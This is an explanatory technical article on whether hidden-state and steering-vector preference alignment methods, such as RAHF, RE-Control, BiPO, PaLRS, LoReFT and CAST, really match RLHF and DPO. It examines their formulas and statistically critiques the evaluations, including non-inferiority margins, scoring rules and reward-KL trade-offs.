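# Whether hidden-state preference alignment methods match RLHF and DPO

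## RLHF, DPO and the methods that act on hidden states

A language model is a neural network that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers first train it to predict very large quantities of text. It can then continue a document fluently, but this training doesn't favour helpful answers over misleading ones. Preference alignment is further training that teaches the model to favour helpful answers, using people's judgements of which answers are better. The two standard approaches are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). Both change the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and stay the same for every prompt. Since 2023, several research groups have worked instead on hidden states, the intermediate numbers a model computes afresh for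 each token. Some report benchmark results that match or exceed those of RLHF or DPO.

### Preference pairs and RLHF

Nearly all of these methods start from preference pairs. A pair is a prompt $x$ with two answers, $y_w$, which a judge preferred, and $y_l$, which the judge rejected (the subscripts stand for "win" and "lose"). The prompt might be a question about why exercise has not led to weight loss, with one answer that explains calorie deficits and another that offers only encouragement.

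The simplest thing to do with a pair is to throw the rejected answer away and train the model to imitate the other one. This is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the language model with weights $\theta$, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before it. The sum shrinks as the model gives more probability to each token of the good answer. SFT needs no comparisons, only answers worth copying, and it usually provides the starting model for RLHF and DPO.

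RLHF has three stages, of which SFT is the first. In the second, developers train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt with an answer and returns a single number $r(x, y)$. The usual training rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which turns a difference in reward into a probability of being preferred:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, and a reward that is higher by 2 gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

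In the third stage the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to a stock of prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's weights so that high-scoring answers become likelier. The algorithm in the RLHF baselines discussed here is proximal policy optimization (PPO). PPO clips each update so that no single step moves the probabilities far, and it relies on a further network, the value network or critic, which estimates the final reward from a half-written answer. The quantity to maximise is

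$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x, y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's own answers, and the second is a penalty. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, the KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from that copy's, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates human judgment. Without the penalty, the policy can drift into text that scores well but that nobody would want to read. A poor reward model can also harm everything that depends on it, as the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, and training a reliable one is hard.

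### DPO

DPO does without the reward model and without reinforcement learning. The trick is algebraic, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets it out in a few steps. For any fixed reward, the RLHF objective above has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\, r(x, y)\Big)$$

The best policy is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$, the partition function, is a sum over every possible answer that makes the probabilities add up to one. Nobody can compute it for real text. But the equation also runs backwards, and gives the reward in terms of the policy: $r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so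 the awkward term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs only the policy, the reference model and the pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\rho_w - \rho_l)\big)\big], \qquad \rho_i = \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i \mid x)$$

The expectation runs over the preference pairs. For each answer, $\rho$ is the log-probability under the model being trained minus the log-probability under the frozen reference model. The two models start out identical, so $\rho_w$ and $\rho_l$ are both zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. If training then raises the preferred answer's log-probability by 5 and lowers the rejected answer's by 5, the sigmoid term becomes $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$ at $\beta = 0.1$, a common setting, and the loss falls to about 0.31. The loss has no separate KL penalty because the reference model and $\beta$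 already account for it.

DPO was also once a new method reported to match RLHF. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced it, reports that it performs as well as or better than existing RLHF algorithms, including PPO, with almost no tuning. The paper leaves open how well a DPO policy handles unfamiliar prompts compared with a policy that learned from an explicit reward model. The methods differ in a relevant way, since PPO trains on answers the policy has just written, while basic DPO trains only on the fixed pairs in the dataset.

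### Hidden states, layers and LoRA

A model turns each input token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's output, using information from earlier tokens. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model often used in this literature, has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers each. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final hidden state by a matrix to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

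In a transformer, the usual design, each layer adds its output to the incoming vector. The running total, called the residual stream, holds the information computed so far about a token. Later layers read from it, so adding a vector at a middle layer affects every layer above. Interpretability research, which studies the inner workings of networks, suggests that many recognisable features correspond to directions in this space. If "an answer people prefer" corresponds to one such direction, or a small set of them, one could shift the hidden states that way and leave most of the model unchanged.

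Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a tool from ordinary fine-tuning, is also relevant here. It freezes a weight matrix and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has 16.8 million numbers, a rank-8 addition requires training only 65,536. After training, developers can fold the addition into the original weights, so the model runs as fast as before.

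### RAHF: moving the states by training the weights

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Preferences through Representation Engineering* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced representation alignment from human feedback (RAHF), which works in three steps.

The first is to teach a model what people prefer, so that there is something in its hidden states to read off. Liu and colleagues do this in two ways. In the single-model variant, SCIT (for single-model contrastive instruction tuning), every answer comes with an instruction. One instruction describes a good, respectful and honest assistant, the other a bad, disrespectful and dishonest one. Preferred answers go with the good instruction and rejected answers with the bad. The loss is

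$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \left(P^+ + \log \frac{\exp(P^+)}{\exp(P^+) + \exp(P^-)}\right)$$

where $P^+$ is the log-probability of an answer under its own instruction and $P^-$ its log-probability under the opposite one. The second term equals $\log \sigma(P^+ - P^-)$, which is the Bradley–Terry comparison again, except that it sets two instructions against each other for one answer. (According to the appendix, the experiments left out the supervised part of the loss, apparently the bare $P^+$.) The Dual variant is plainer. It fine-tunes two copies of the model by SFT, one on the preferred answers and one on the rejected answers.

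The second step collects hidden states. Liu and colleagues feed in the same question and the same answer twice, once under the good instruction and once under the bad, and record the hidden states at each token. In SCIT both passes go through the one model. In Dual the good instruction goes to the "preferred" copy and the bad one to the "dispreferred" copy. Because the answer is identical in both passes, the tokens line up and the states can be subtracted:

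$$v_l = A_{p^+,\pi,l} - A_{p^-,\pi,l}$$

$A$ stands for the hidden states, $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the two instructions, $\pi$ for the model and $l$ for the layer. Liu and colleagues call $v_l$ a difference vector, but it varies from token to token and from example to example.

In the third step they return to the starting model, attach a LoRA adapter and train it so that the adapted model's hidden states land where the starting model's states would be after a push of $\alpha$ times the difference:

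$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{Align}} = \big\|\, A_{p,\pi_{\mathrm{LoRA}},l} - \big(A_{p,\pi_{\mathrm{base}},l} + \alpha v_l\big) \big\|_2$$

They describe this as a mean squared error, so at this stage the adapter solves a regression problem with vectors as targets and doesn't compare better and worse answers. They set $\alpha$ to 5 and give the target layers as (10, 20, 2), which seems to mean every second layer between the 10th and the 20th. Results on one benchmark dropped when they changed $\alpha$ to 1 or 10, and when they moved the intervention toward the bottom or top layers. They say Dual has an added weakness, because its two separately trained copies may represent the same text differently, and the subtraction then includes that mismatch along with the preference. For Dual they also used only the first 64 tokens of each answer, since the instruction's influence fades as the answer goes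 on.

RAHF is therefore closer to ordinary fine-tuning than its name suggests. It takes its training target from hidden states, but it produces an ordinary model with altered weights and doesn't intervene while that model generates text. Training also involves fine-tuning one or two extra models, which the user discards afterwards.

### RE-Control: following a value network at each token

Kong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Representation Editing*, present RE-Control, a method that aligns a model without changing its weights. It uses control theory, the mathematics of steering a system that changes over time. RE-Control treats the model's internal state as a system that changes with each new token, and adds a small correction to it at every step.

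Kong and colleagues train a value network $V_\phi$, which has two or three layers, to determine which way to correct the hidden states. They first collect the unmodified model's answers to the prompts in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of 161,000 training pairs. They save the last-layer hidden state at every token and score the finished answers with an existing reward model. The value network learns to predict the final score from a hidden state partway through the answer. Its training target is the reward at the last token and, at each earlier token, the network's own estimate at the next token. This use of the Bellman equation spreads the final score back along the answer.

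At generation time the correction $u_t$ for token $t$ starts at zero and climbs the value network's slope:

$$u_t \leftarrow u_t + \alpha \nabla_{s_t} V_\phi(s_t + u_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the hidden state, $\nabla$ the gradient (the direction in which the predicted reward rises fastest) and $\alpha$ a step size, unrelated to the $\alpha$ in RAHF. After a set number of steps, the model picks its next token from the corrected state, and the process repeats. The experiments on Vicuna-7B, a chat model built on Llama, used 30 steps of size 0.5 per token.

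The full objective penalizes the size of the correction, which serves the same purpose as the KL term in RLHF. In practice, Kong and colleagues drop the explicit penalty and instead keep the steps small and few. When they raised the step size and number of steps too far, the text's coherence and diversity fell almost to zero.

RE-Control is closer to older methods than the phrase "representation editing" implies. It still needs a reward model, so it replaces only the last stage of RLHF, and its value network does much the same job as PPO's critic. It also edits only the last layer. The model computes token scores as $W(o_t + u_t)$, where $o_t$ is the last-layer state, $u_t$ is the correction and $W$ is the output matrix, which is the same as adding $W u_t$ to the scores. The correction therefore affects later tokens only through the choice of the next token.

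### Steering vectors: BiPO and PaLRS

A steering vector is a fixed vector that a user adds to a model's hidden states at one layer, whatever the prompt. The established way to get one is to run the model on contrasting texts and average the difference in hidden states. A common recipe, contrastive activation addition, takes multiple-choice questions, appends either the letter of the target behaviour or the letter of its opposite, and averages the difference at that letter. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found a fault in this recipe in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. In one of their examples, the question offers a choice between secretly keeping buried gold and reporting it. Even when they appended the letter for keeping the gold and applied the wealth-seeking vector, the model went on to recommend honesty, so its hidden state at the letter was evidently a poor guide to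 what it would write next.

Their alternative, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), learns the vector from complete answers. It takes the DPO loss and changes what there is to train:

$$\min_v\; -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(d\beta \log \frac{\pi_{L+1}(r_T \mid A_L(q) + dv)}{\pi_{L+1}(r_T \mid A_L(q))} - d\beta \log \frac{\pi_{L+1}(r_O \mid A_L(q) + dv)}{\pi_{L+1}(r_O \mid A_L(q))}\right)\right]$$

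The question is $q$, the answer that shows the target behaviour is $r_T$, and the answer that shows the opposite is $r_O$. $A_L(q)$ denotes the hidden states at layer $L$, and $\pi_{L+1}$ the rest of the model above that layer. Training changes only the vector $v$. The model with the vector replaces DPO's policy, and the same model without it is the reference. The coefficient $d$ is randomly set to $+1$ or $-1$. When it is $-1$, the method subtracts the vector and rewards the opposite answer. This training makes one vector work in both directions, so a user can scale it up or down or reverse it.

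Other researchers have since used BiPO. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) applied it to Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion weights to make them more or less relationship-seeking, and found that the vector worked best in the middle layers. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (2025), however, suggests that the tie to the reference model limits the vector when the desired change is drastic, and cites recent evidence that BiPO works less well on production-sized models.

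PaLRS, short for preference alignment via residual steering, goes back to averaging and involves no training at all. La Cava and Tagarelli (2025), in *Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering*, take about 100 preference pairs and run the model once over the chosen and the rejected answers, without the questions. For a range of middle and late layers, and for several token positions, they compute the mean hidden state of each group and subtract:

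$$\mathbf{r}_{i,\ell} = \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(+)}_{i,\ell} - \boldsymbol{\mu}^{(-)}_{i,\ell}$$

where $i$ is the position and $\ell$ the layer. This gives many candidate vectors. They keep the one that points most strongly along the average state of the chosen answers, rescale it to the length of that average, and add it, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the states at its layer whenever the model writes. The strength needs tuning for each model and task. Too much of it pushes performance below that of the untouched model.

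The preference pairs in the experiments come from mathematics and programming, where the preferred answer is usually the correct one. This is a narrower notion of preference than RLHF is usually used for.

### Small trained interventions: LoReFT and CAST

A fixed vector pushes every state the same way. LoReFT, which *ReFT* (2024) introduced, makes the push depend on the state:

$$h_{\mathrm{new}} = h - R^\top R h + R^\top (W h + b)$$

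In the LoReFT formula, $h$ is a hidden state. The rows of the matrix $R$ are a few directions of length one at right angles to each other, and $Rh$ gives the state's current coordinates along them. The formula replaces these with learned coordinates, $Wh + b$, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged. If $W$ equals $R$, the edit only adds the constant $R^\top b$, so LoReFT becomes a steering vector. The extra freedom requires more parameters. By the formula in *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026), a rank-4 LoReFT edit on states of 4,096 numbers has about 33,000 parameters, compared with about 4,100 for a steering vector.

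LoReFT edits the hidden states of a few tokens at the beginning and end of the prompt, at chosen layers of a frozen model. For text generation, it trains these edits with the SFT loss, which uses no rejected answers. In its original form, LoReFT is therefore a parameter-efficient substitute for fine-tuning in general rather than a preference method.

CAST (causal activation state transition), described by Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, is one method that acts on hidden states. To decide where to intervene, they switch off one component of the model at a time, typically an attention head (one of the parallel units with which a layer draws on earlier tokens), and measure how much the model's tendency toward the preferred behaviour rises or falls. They use the results to select heads, usually eight, and add a learned change to each head's output before it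 enters the residual stream. The change is either a constant vector or a low-rank function of the head's current state, and the user can apply it to the prompt alone or to every token.

Training uses preference pairs and once more follows DPO. Write $s_\theta(y)$ for the controlled model's score for an answer, $s_0(y)$ for the same model's score with the control off, and $y^+$ and $y^-$ for the preferred and rejected answers. Apart from a small penalty on the size of the controllers, the loss is

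$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,(s_\theta(y^+) - s_\theta(y^-)) - (s_0(y^+) - s_0(y^-))\,]\big)$$

If the score were the log-probability of the whole answer, this would be the DPO loss exactly. Zhang and colleagues instead use averages per token: the mean log-probability on two of their tasks and, on the third, the mean lead of each correct token over its nearest rival. The resemblance is therefore one of form, and they are careful to say that the equivalence does not carry over to the model's actual output probabilities. (An unrelated method, conditional activation steering, shares the abbreviation CAST.)

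### What the papers claim

The claims made for the six methods differ considerably in strength and in which method they use for comparison, although the six often appear together in lists of alternatives to RLHF and DPO.

| Method | Rival | Claim |
|---|---|---|
| RAHF | RLHF with PPO, DPO and other methods without reinforcement learning | "outperformed RLHF and other RL-free approaches" |
| RE-Control | Abstract: other test-time methods | Better results, with fewer resources than fine-tuning |
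| RE-Control | Later section: PPO and DPO | "a competitive alternative to fine-tuning methods" |
| BiPO | Steering vectors from averaged hidden states | "more effective steering vectors" |
| PaLRS | DPO and SimPO, a DPO variant without a reference model | Better performance "with great time-savings" |
| LoReFT | LoRA and other cheap forms of fine-tuning | "almost always outperform state-of-the-art PEFTs" |
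| CAST | DPO | "DPO-competitive operating points across three preference domains" |

RAHF makes the broadest claim, in its introduction, where it covers both human evaluation and automatic measures. Its abstract is milder and calls the method effective, efficient and easy to implement. Kong and colleagues are more reserved still. Their abstract compares RE-Control only with other test-time methods, which act while the model generates and leave its weights unchanged, such as better prompts. They compare it with PPO and DPO only in a later analysis, where they report a higher average reward and more wins as judged by GPT-4, an OpenAI model.

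In their conclusion, La Cava and Tagarelli describe a "consistently superior alternative" to DPO and SimPO, but the evidence for this claim comes from mathematics and code. Zhang and colleagues claim only parity and concede that it depends on the task and the measure.

The table includes BiPO and LoReFT because later papers cite them alongside the other methods or compare against them. Cao and colleagues designed BiPO to improve on averaged vectors, while *ReFT* aimed to improve on LoRA, and neither abstract mentions matching RLHF or DPO. This difference tends to be overlooked. In their survey of earlier work, Zhang and colleagues list RAHF, RE-Control, BiPO, PaLRS and LoReFT with several other steering methods, and conclude that these studies establish that such control "can reach strong alignment baselines". The original papers on RAHF, RE-Control and PaLRS do report this.

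## What would count as a match

The claim that a hidden-state method matches RLHF or DPO rests on several premises, and most papers leave some of them unstated. Written out, the argument runs as follows:

- P1, competent baselines: the researchers compared the new method with an RLHF or DPO model trained well enough to show what that method can do.
- P2, valid measures: the scores track what people prefer.
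- P3, adequate safety tests: the comparison includes harmful requests, because developers also use preference training to make models refuse them.
- P4, costs counted alike: the bill for each method covers the same items.
- P5, results that carry over: the result holds for other models, and other research groups can obtain it.
- Conclusion: a developer could use the hidden-state method in place of RLHF or DPO and lose nothing that matters.

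A modest claim, such as "CAST scored about as well as this DPO model on this test," needs hardly any of these premises. P4 has no bearing on quality, but it is usually the reason for wanting the new method. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models, usefully defines a method as having an efficiency gain over another when its outcome is not materially worse and it demonstrably uses less of at least one resource. P1 can also fail in either direction, because a badly trained DPO model makes the hidden-state method look better by comparison, and a badly tuned steering vector does the same for DPO.

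Even if all five premises are granted, "match" is ambiguous. Researchers use it for at least four different findings, and a method can pass one of these tests and fail another. It can mean that a statistical test did not detect a difference. It can mean that the data rule out any deficit larger than a margin fixed beforehand, called the non-inferiority margin. Where researchers can compute the reward, it can mean equal reward at equal KL divergence. It can also mean that judges who see the two methods' answers side by side pick each about half the time.

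*Direct Hidden-State Alignment*, the September 2026 paper on CAST, is a good worked example because it reports intervals for many of its comparisons, along with the details needed to interpret them.

### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

One of its tasks uses TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with human-written summaries. Zhang and colleagues had each model summarise the same 512 posts. A model judge, DeepSeek's deepseek-v4-pro, compared every summary with the human one twice, swapping the order the second time. A summary scores 1 if it wins both times, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses both. The win rate is the average score. They ran the test on two starting models, GPT-J (six billion weights) and LION (a Llama model with eight billion), intervening either at every token or only on the prompt.

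| Model and timing | SFT | DPO | CAST | CAST minus DPO (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, every token | 44.43 | 62.11 | 61.72 | −0.39 (−3.91 to 3.12) |
| GPT-J, prompt only | 44.43 | 62.11 | 52.83 | −9.28 (none published) |
| LION, every token | 71.39 | 84.67 | 79.10 | −5.57 (−8.30 to −2.93) |
| LION, prompt only | 71.39 | 84.67 | 82.81 | −1.86 (−4.69 to 1.07) |

The intervals come from resampling the 512 posts 5,000 times. They show how much the difference might change with another sample of similar posts, but not how much it might change after retraining the models.

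Two of the intervals include zero, so CAST and DPO do not differ significantly in those two rows. That is weak evidence of a match, because intervals widen when researchers test less. With 20 posts instead of 512, the GPT-J interval would reach about 18 points either way, and even a 15-point deficit would not be significant. The 5.57-point deficit on LION, which is clearly significant in the table, would not be significant either. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) explains that a non-significant result is consistent with two equal methods and also with too small a sample. Zhang and colleagues give the same warning about their own intervals.

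Non-inferiority reverses the burden of proof. Write $\Delta$ for the new method's score minus the old one's and $m$ for the margin. The starting assumption is now that the new method is worse by at least $m$, and the data have to overturn it. In practice the whole 95% interval must lie above $-m$:

$$\hat\Delta - 1.96\,\mathrm{SE} > -m$$

where $\hat\Delta$ is the measured difference and SE its standard error. Equivalence is stricter, since it also requires the new method not to be better by more than $m$. Too small a sample now counts against the claim, because it widens the interval.

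The two standards can also disagree in the other direction. *NOLLI* (2026), a benchmark of puzzles in English and Korean, allowed a margin of 10 percentage points between the languages. Four models showed a statistically detectable gap on paired puzzles, but the largest was 4.8 points, so by that standard their performance in the two languages was equivalent.

### What 512 posts can exclude

Zhang and colleagues set no non-inferiority margin in advance, so any margin applied now would be chosen after seeing the results. One alternative is to report the smallest margin at which the data would show non-inferiority, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does in a study of what language models can report about their own computation. Here that margin is the absolute value of each interval's lower end: 3.91 points for GPT-J with every-token control, and 4.69 points for LION with prompt-only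 control. (A one-sided test at the 5% level is less strict and gives about 3.3 and 4.3.) The data are therefore compatible with CAST being almost 4 points worse than DPO on GPT-J and more than 4.5 points worse on LION.

Whether that is close enough depends on the margin. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* uses a 2-point margin for comparisons of accuracy, and neither result passes at that margin. The GPT-J comparison could hardly have passed, whatever CAST's true quality. Its interval implies that the score difference on a single post has a standard deviation of about 41 points, so even a measured difference of zero would not have ruled out a deficit of up to 3.5 points. If the two methods were equal, a test would need roughly 3,200 posts to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 2-point deficit.

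Drug regulators have a better basis for a margin than a round number. Researchers often cannot give seriously ill patients a placebo, so they compare a new drug with an established one and ask how much of the established drug's benefit the new one could be losing. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016) distinguishes two margins. M1 is the whole effect of the established drug over placebo, so a new drug that might be worse by M1 might do nothing at all. M2 is the largest loss that doctors would accept, and it can never exceed M1. In the guidance's example, past trials showed that streptokinase, an older heart attack drug, cut mortality by 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 at the cautious end of the estimate. Regulators wanted a newer drug, reteplase, to preserve at least half of that 2.1-point benefit, so its trial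 had to rule out mortality more than 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase.

The same reasoning carries over to TL;DR, with SFT in the role of placebo. DPO gained 17.68 points over SFT on GPT-J and 13.28 on LION. If CAST must keep at least half of that gain, the margins are 8.84 and 6.64 points. GPT-J with every-token control passes, and so does LION with prompt-only control. (The FDA would start from the cautious end of DPO's gain, for which Zhang and colleagues publish no interval. If it were about as wide as the others, the margins would shrink to around 7 and 5 points, and both results would still pass.)

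This is a real result in CAST's favour, but it depends on using a different timing for each model, because neither timing passes on both. With every-token control, the interval for LION extends to a deficit of 8.30 points, beyond the 6.64 allowed. With prompt-only control, GPT-J loses 9.28 points, more than half of DPO's gain even before allowing for sampling error. Zhang and colleagues report both timings, and they chose other settings, such as the strength of the intervention, without looking at the test posts. But a reader who picks the better timing for each model after seeing the scores gives CAST two attempts and DPO only one. Choosing the timing on separate validation posts and then running the test once would remove this problem.

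The choice of margin can also hide a real loss. *NOLLI*'s 10-point margin would allow a method here to lose three quarters of DPO's gain, though it may be sensible for comparing puzzle scores across languages. Under that margin, CAST with every-token control on LION would count as non-inferior, although it is significantly worse than DPO and may have lost up to 62% of DPO's gain.

### One model, two measures

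Whether two methods match also depends on the measure. *Context-DPO* (Bi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) introduced ConFiQA, which tests whether a model answers from a supplied passage when the passage contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, if the passage falsely states that the company Kering owns Arsenal football club, the desired answer to "Who owns Arsenal F.C.?" is Kering. Zhang and colleagues scored 2,048 such questions per model by whether the desired answer appeared anywhere in the output (answer occurrence) and by whether the output consisted of that answer alone (exact match).

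| | Llama-3-8B, occurrence | Llama-3-8B, exact | Qwen2-7B, occurrence | Qwen2-7B, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.42 | 3.71 | 39.26 | 0.15 |
| DPO | 88.92 | 43.99 | 79.30 | 3.86 |
| CAST, every token | 81.93 | 0.00 | 82.96 | 16.31 |
| CAST, prompt only | 82.52 | 64.65 | 66.75 | 24.95 |

On Llama-3-8B, CAST with every-token control scores 81.93% on occurrence and exactly zero on exact match, against DPO's 88.92% and 43.99%. Prompt-only control leaves occurrence almost unchanged and raises exact match to 64.65%, about 20 points above DPO. So CAST is a little worse than DPO on occurrence, but on exact match it is far worse with every-token control and far better with prompt-only control. On Qwen2-7B, every-token control beats DPO on both measures, and the intervals for both differences exclude zero.

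The exact-match score of zero makes the outputs seem worse than they are. One output reads "Jane Conrad, a social worker and activist" where the desired answer is "Jane Conrad". That counts as an occurrence but fails exact match, though few people would call it wrong. Exact match is largely a test of format. Bi and colleagues trained their DPO models on preferred answers that were chains of reasoning ending in the answer, so nothing in that data taught the models to give a bare name. Zhang and colleagues set CAST's strength with a formula that rewards short exact answers and penalises length. This difference may explain much of CAST's lead in the exact-match columns.

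Answer occurrence counts some wrong outputs as matches. For example, an output stating that Tim Story did not direct the 2001 film *Planet of the Apes* counts as a hit for "Tim Story". To avoid this, Bi and colleagues exclude negations, and also answers that mention the original fact. Under that rule, their DPO-trained Llama-3-8B averages 57.7% over the three parts of ConFiQA, up from 29.4% before training. Under the looser rule, the DPO model scores 88.92% and the starting model 59.42%. The prompts and the mix of questions may differ between the two papers, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap of about 30 points suggests that the scoring rule affects the results far more than the choice between CAST and DPO, which differ by 7 points. Nobody has published CAST's score under the stricter rule.

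### Equal reward at equal KL

Scores alone are not enough to compare methods, because a policy can usually raise its reward by drifting further from its starting model. *Direct Preference Optimization* therefore argues for judging methods on both reward and KL, which measures this drift. A slightly higher reward at a much higher KL is not necessarily an improvement. In its experiment, a model continues the opening of an IMDb film review and earns a reward when a classifier finds the result positive. *Direct Preference Optimization* reports 22 training runs across several methods, most of them with different limits on drift, with each model evaluated every 100 steps. Plotting reward against KL shows each method's frontier, which is the best reward it reached at each level of drift. DPO's frontier lay above PPO's throughout.

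By this standard, two methods match if their frontiers coincide, or at least if neither frontier is clearly above the other in the range people care about.

Zhang and colleagues ran a similar task with GPT-2-large and 2,048 review openings. Their reward is the classifier's probability of "positive" minus its probability of "negative", so it runs from −1 to 1. The DPO model reaches a reward of 0.8604 at a KL of 0.0183. They measured CAST at ten strengths and found by interpolation that it reaches the same reward at a KL of about 0.0166, which is 9% lower than DPO's.

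This is CAST's best result among the three tasks, but it shows only that CAST's curve beats a single DPO model. A DPO run with a different $\beta$ or an earlier stop might have reached the same reward with less drift. The 9% figure also has no uncertainty interval, and each reward is measured on one sampled continuation per opening.

*Direct Preference Optimization* also sums the KL over all the tokens in a text, while Zhang and colleagues average it over tokens. Their DPO model wrote about 230 tokens per review and CAST about 213, so the summed values would be roughly 4.2 for DPO and 3.5 for CAST. On that scale CAST's advantage is closer to 16%, partly because it writes shorter reviews.

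They also applied CAST on top of the DPO model, where it is less clear which model is better. In one configuration, the reward rose from 0.8604 to 0.9405 while the KL rose from 0.0183 to 0.0279. Because the KL also rose, the higher reward could simply reflect a move further along the same reward-KL frontier. To tell, one would need to know what reward DPO achieves at a KL of 0.0279.

### A direct contest

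The TL;DR experiment compared CAST and DPO separately with the human summaries, and Zhang and colleagues state that the win rates are not head-to-head results. Two methods can have the same win rate against human summaries even if one is consistently better than the other. Suppose both beat the human summary on the same 62 of 100 posts and lose on the other 38, but one method writes a slightly better summary than the other on every post. Both have a win rate of 62%, but the better method would win all 100 direct comparisons.

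A comparison with a third party separates two methods only on posts where their verdicts differ. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the fixed opponent, or anchor, on a benchmark of 750 prompts. Between 45% and 61% of comparisons were useful in this sense, and the share was lowest when the anchor was the strongest model, which beat nearly every other model. A weak anchor also makes many comparisons uninformative, because nearly every model beats it. LION's results have this problem, since its DPO model beats the human summary about 85% of the time and CAST beats it about 83% of the time. Leaving split verdicts aside, both must have won on at least two thirds of the posts, and those posts can't be used to tell which is better.

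Don-Yehiya and colleagues also calculated that detecting a 55-to-45 edge between two models with 80% reliability takes 617 prompts on which the verdicts differ, or 1,372 prompts in total if the verdicts differ on only 45% of them. The TL;DR test had 512 prompts. For three models or fewer, Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise comparing the models directly, without an anchor.

Short of that, the Bradley–Terry model can roughly estimate how two methods would fare against each other from their win rates against the same opponent. For GPT-J, win rates of 61.72% for CAST and 62.11% for DPO imply that CAST would win just under 50% of direct contests with DPO. For LION, 82.81% and 84.67% imply about 47%, so a gap of under 2 points near the top of the scale corresponds to a larger gap in a direct contest. At the less favourable timing, the estimate is about 41% for both models.

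The conversion assumes that preferences are transitive, so that strength against one opponent carries over to another. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) tested this with 20 models in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* and found that it holds only approximately. Their judge, GPT-4-Turbo, rated a GPT-4-Turbo entry even with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its contests with Claude-3-Opus. If preferences were transitive, the GPT-4-Turbo entry would also have beaten Claude-3-Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. The 20 models' overall results contained no cycles. On single prompts, however, contradictory preferences were about twice as common among three similar models (8.5%) as among three that were far apart (4.0%). Only 20% of the models kept the same rank whichever model Xu and colleagues used as the fixed opponent. A 4-point error is larger than the gap between LION's implied 47% and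 an even contest, so the conversion cannot determine which model would win.

*Direct Preference Optimization* compares DPO with PPO both indirectly and directly. Against human TL;DR summaries, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO 57%. The Bradley–Terry conversion predicts from these rates that DPO would beat PPO 54% of the time. In the direct comparison, which used a slightly different sampling setting for DPO, human judges preferred DPO 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the instructions asked for concise summaries and 47% when they did not. Changing the instructions reversed the winner, so the reliability of even a direct comparison depends on the judge.

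### What "evaluation-matched" leaves open

Zhang and colleagues describe DPO as an evaluation-matched reference. All methods in a comparison, including the additional baselines they ran, BiPO and LoReFT, used the same test inputs, text-generation rules and scorer. The training was not matched, because they downloaded DPO checkpoints that other people had released: two from Bi and colleagues for ConFiQA, one for IMDb and two for TL;DR. They trained CAST on 240 preference pairs per model for ConFiQA, 1,024 for IMDb and 8,192 for TL;DR. The developers of the DPO models chose their own training data and had their own computing budgets.

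The tables compare CAST with particular DPO models, and they can't separate the effect of the method from the effect of its data. CAST may have achieved with 240 pairs what took DPO far more. But the published scores don't rule out that DPO would also have done well on the same 240 pairs, or that a better-tuned DPO run would have scored higher than CAST.

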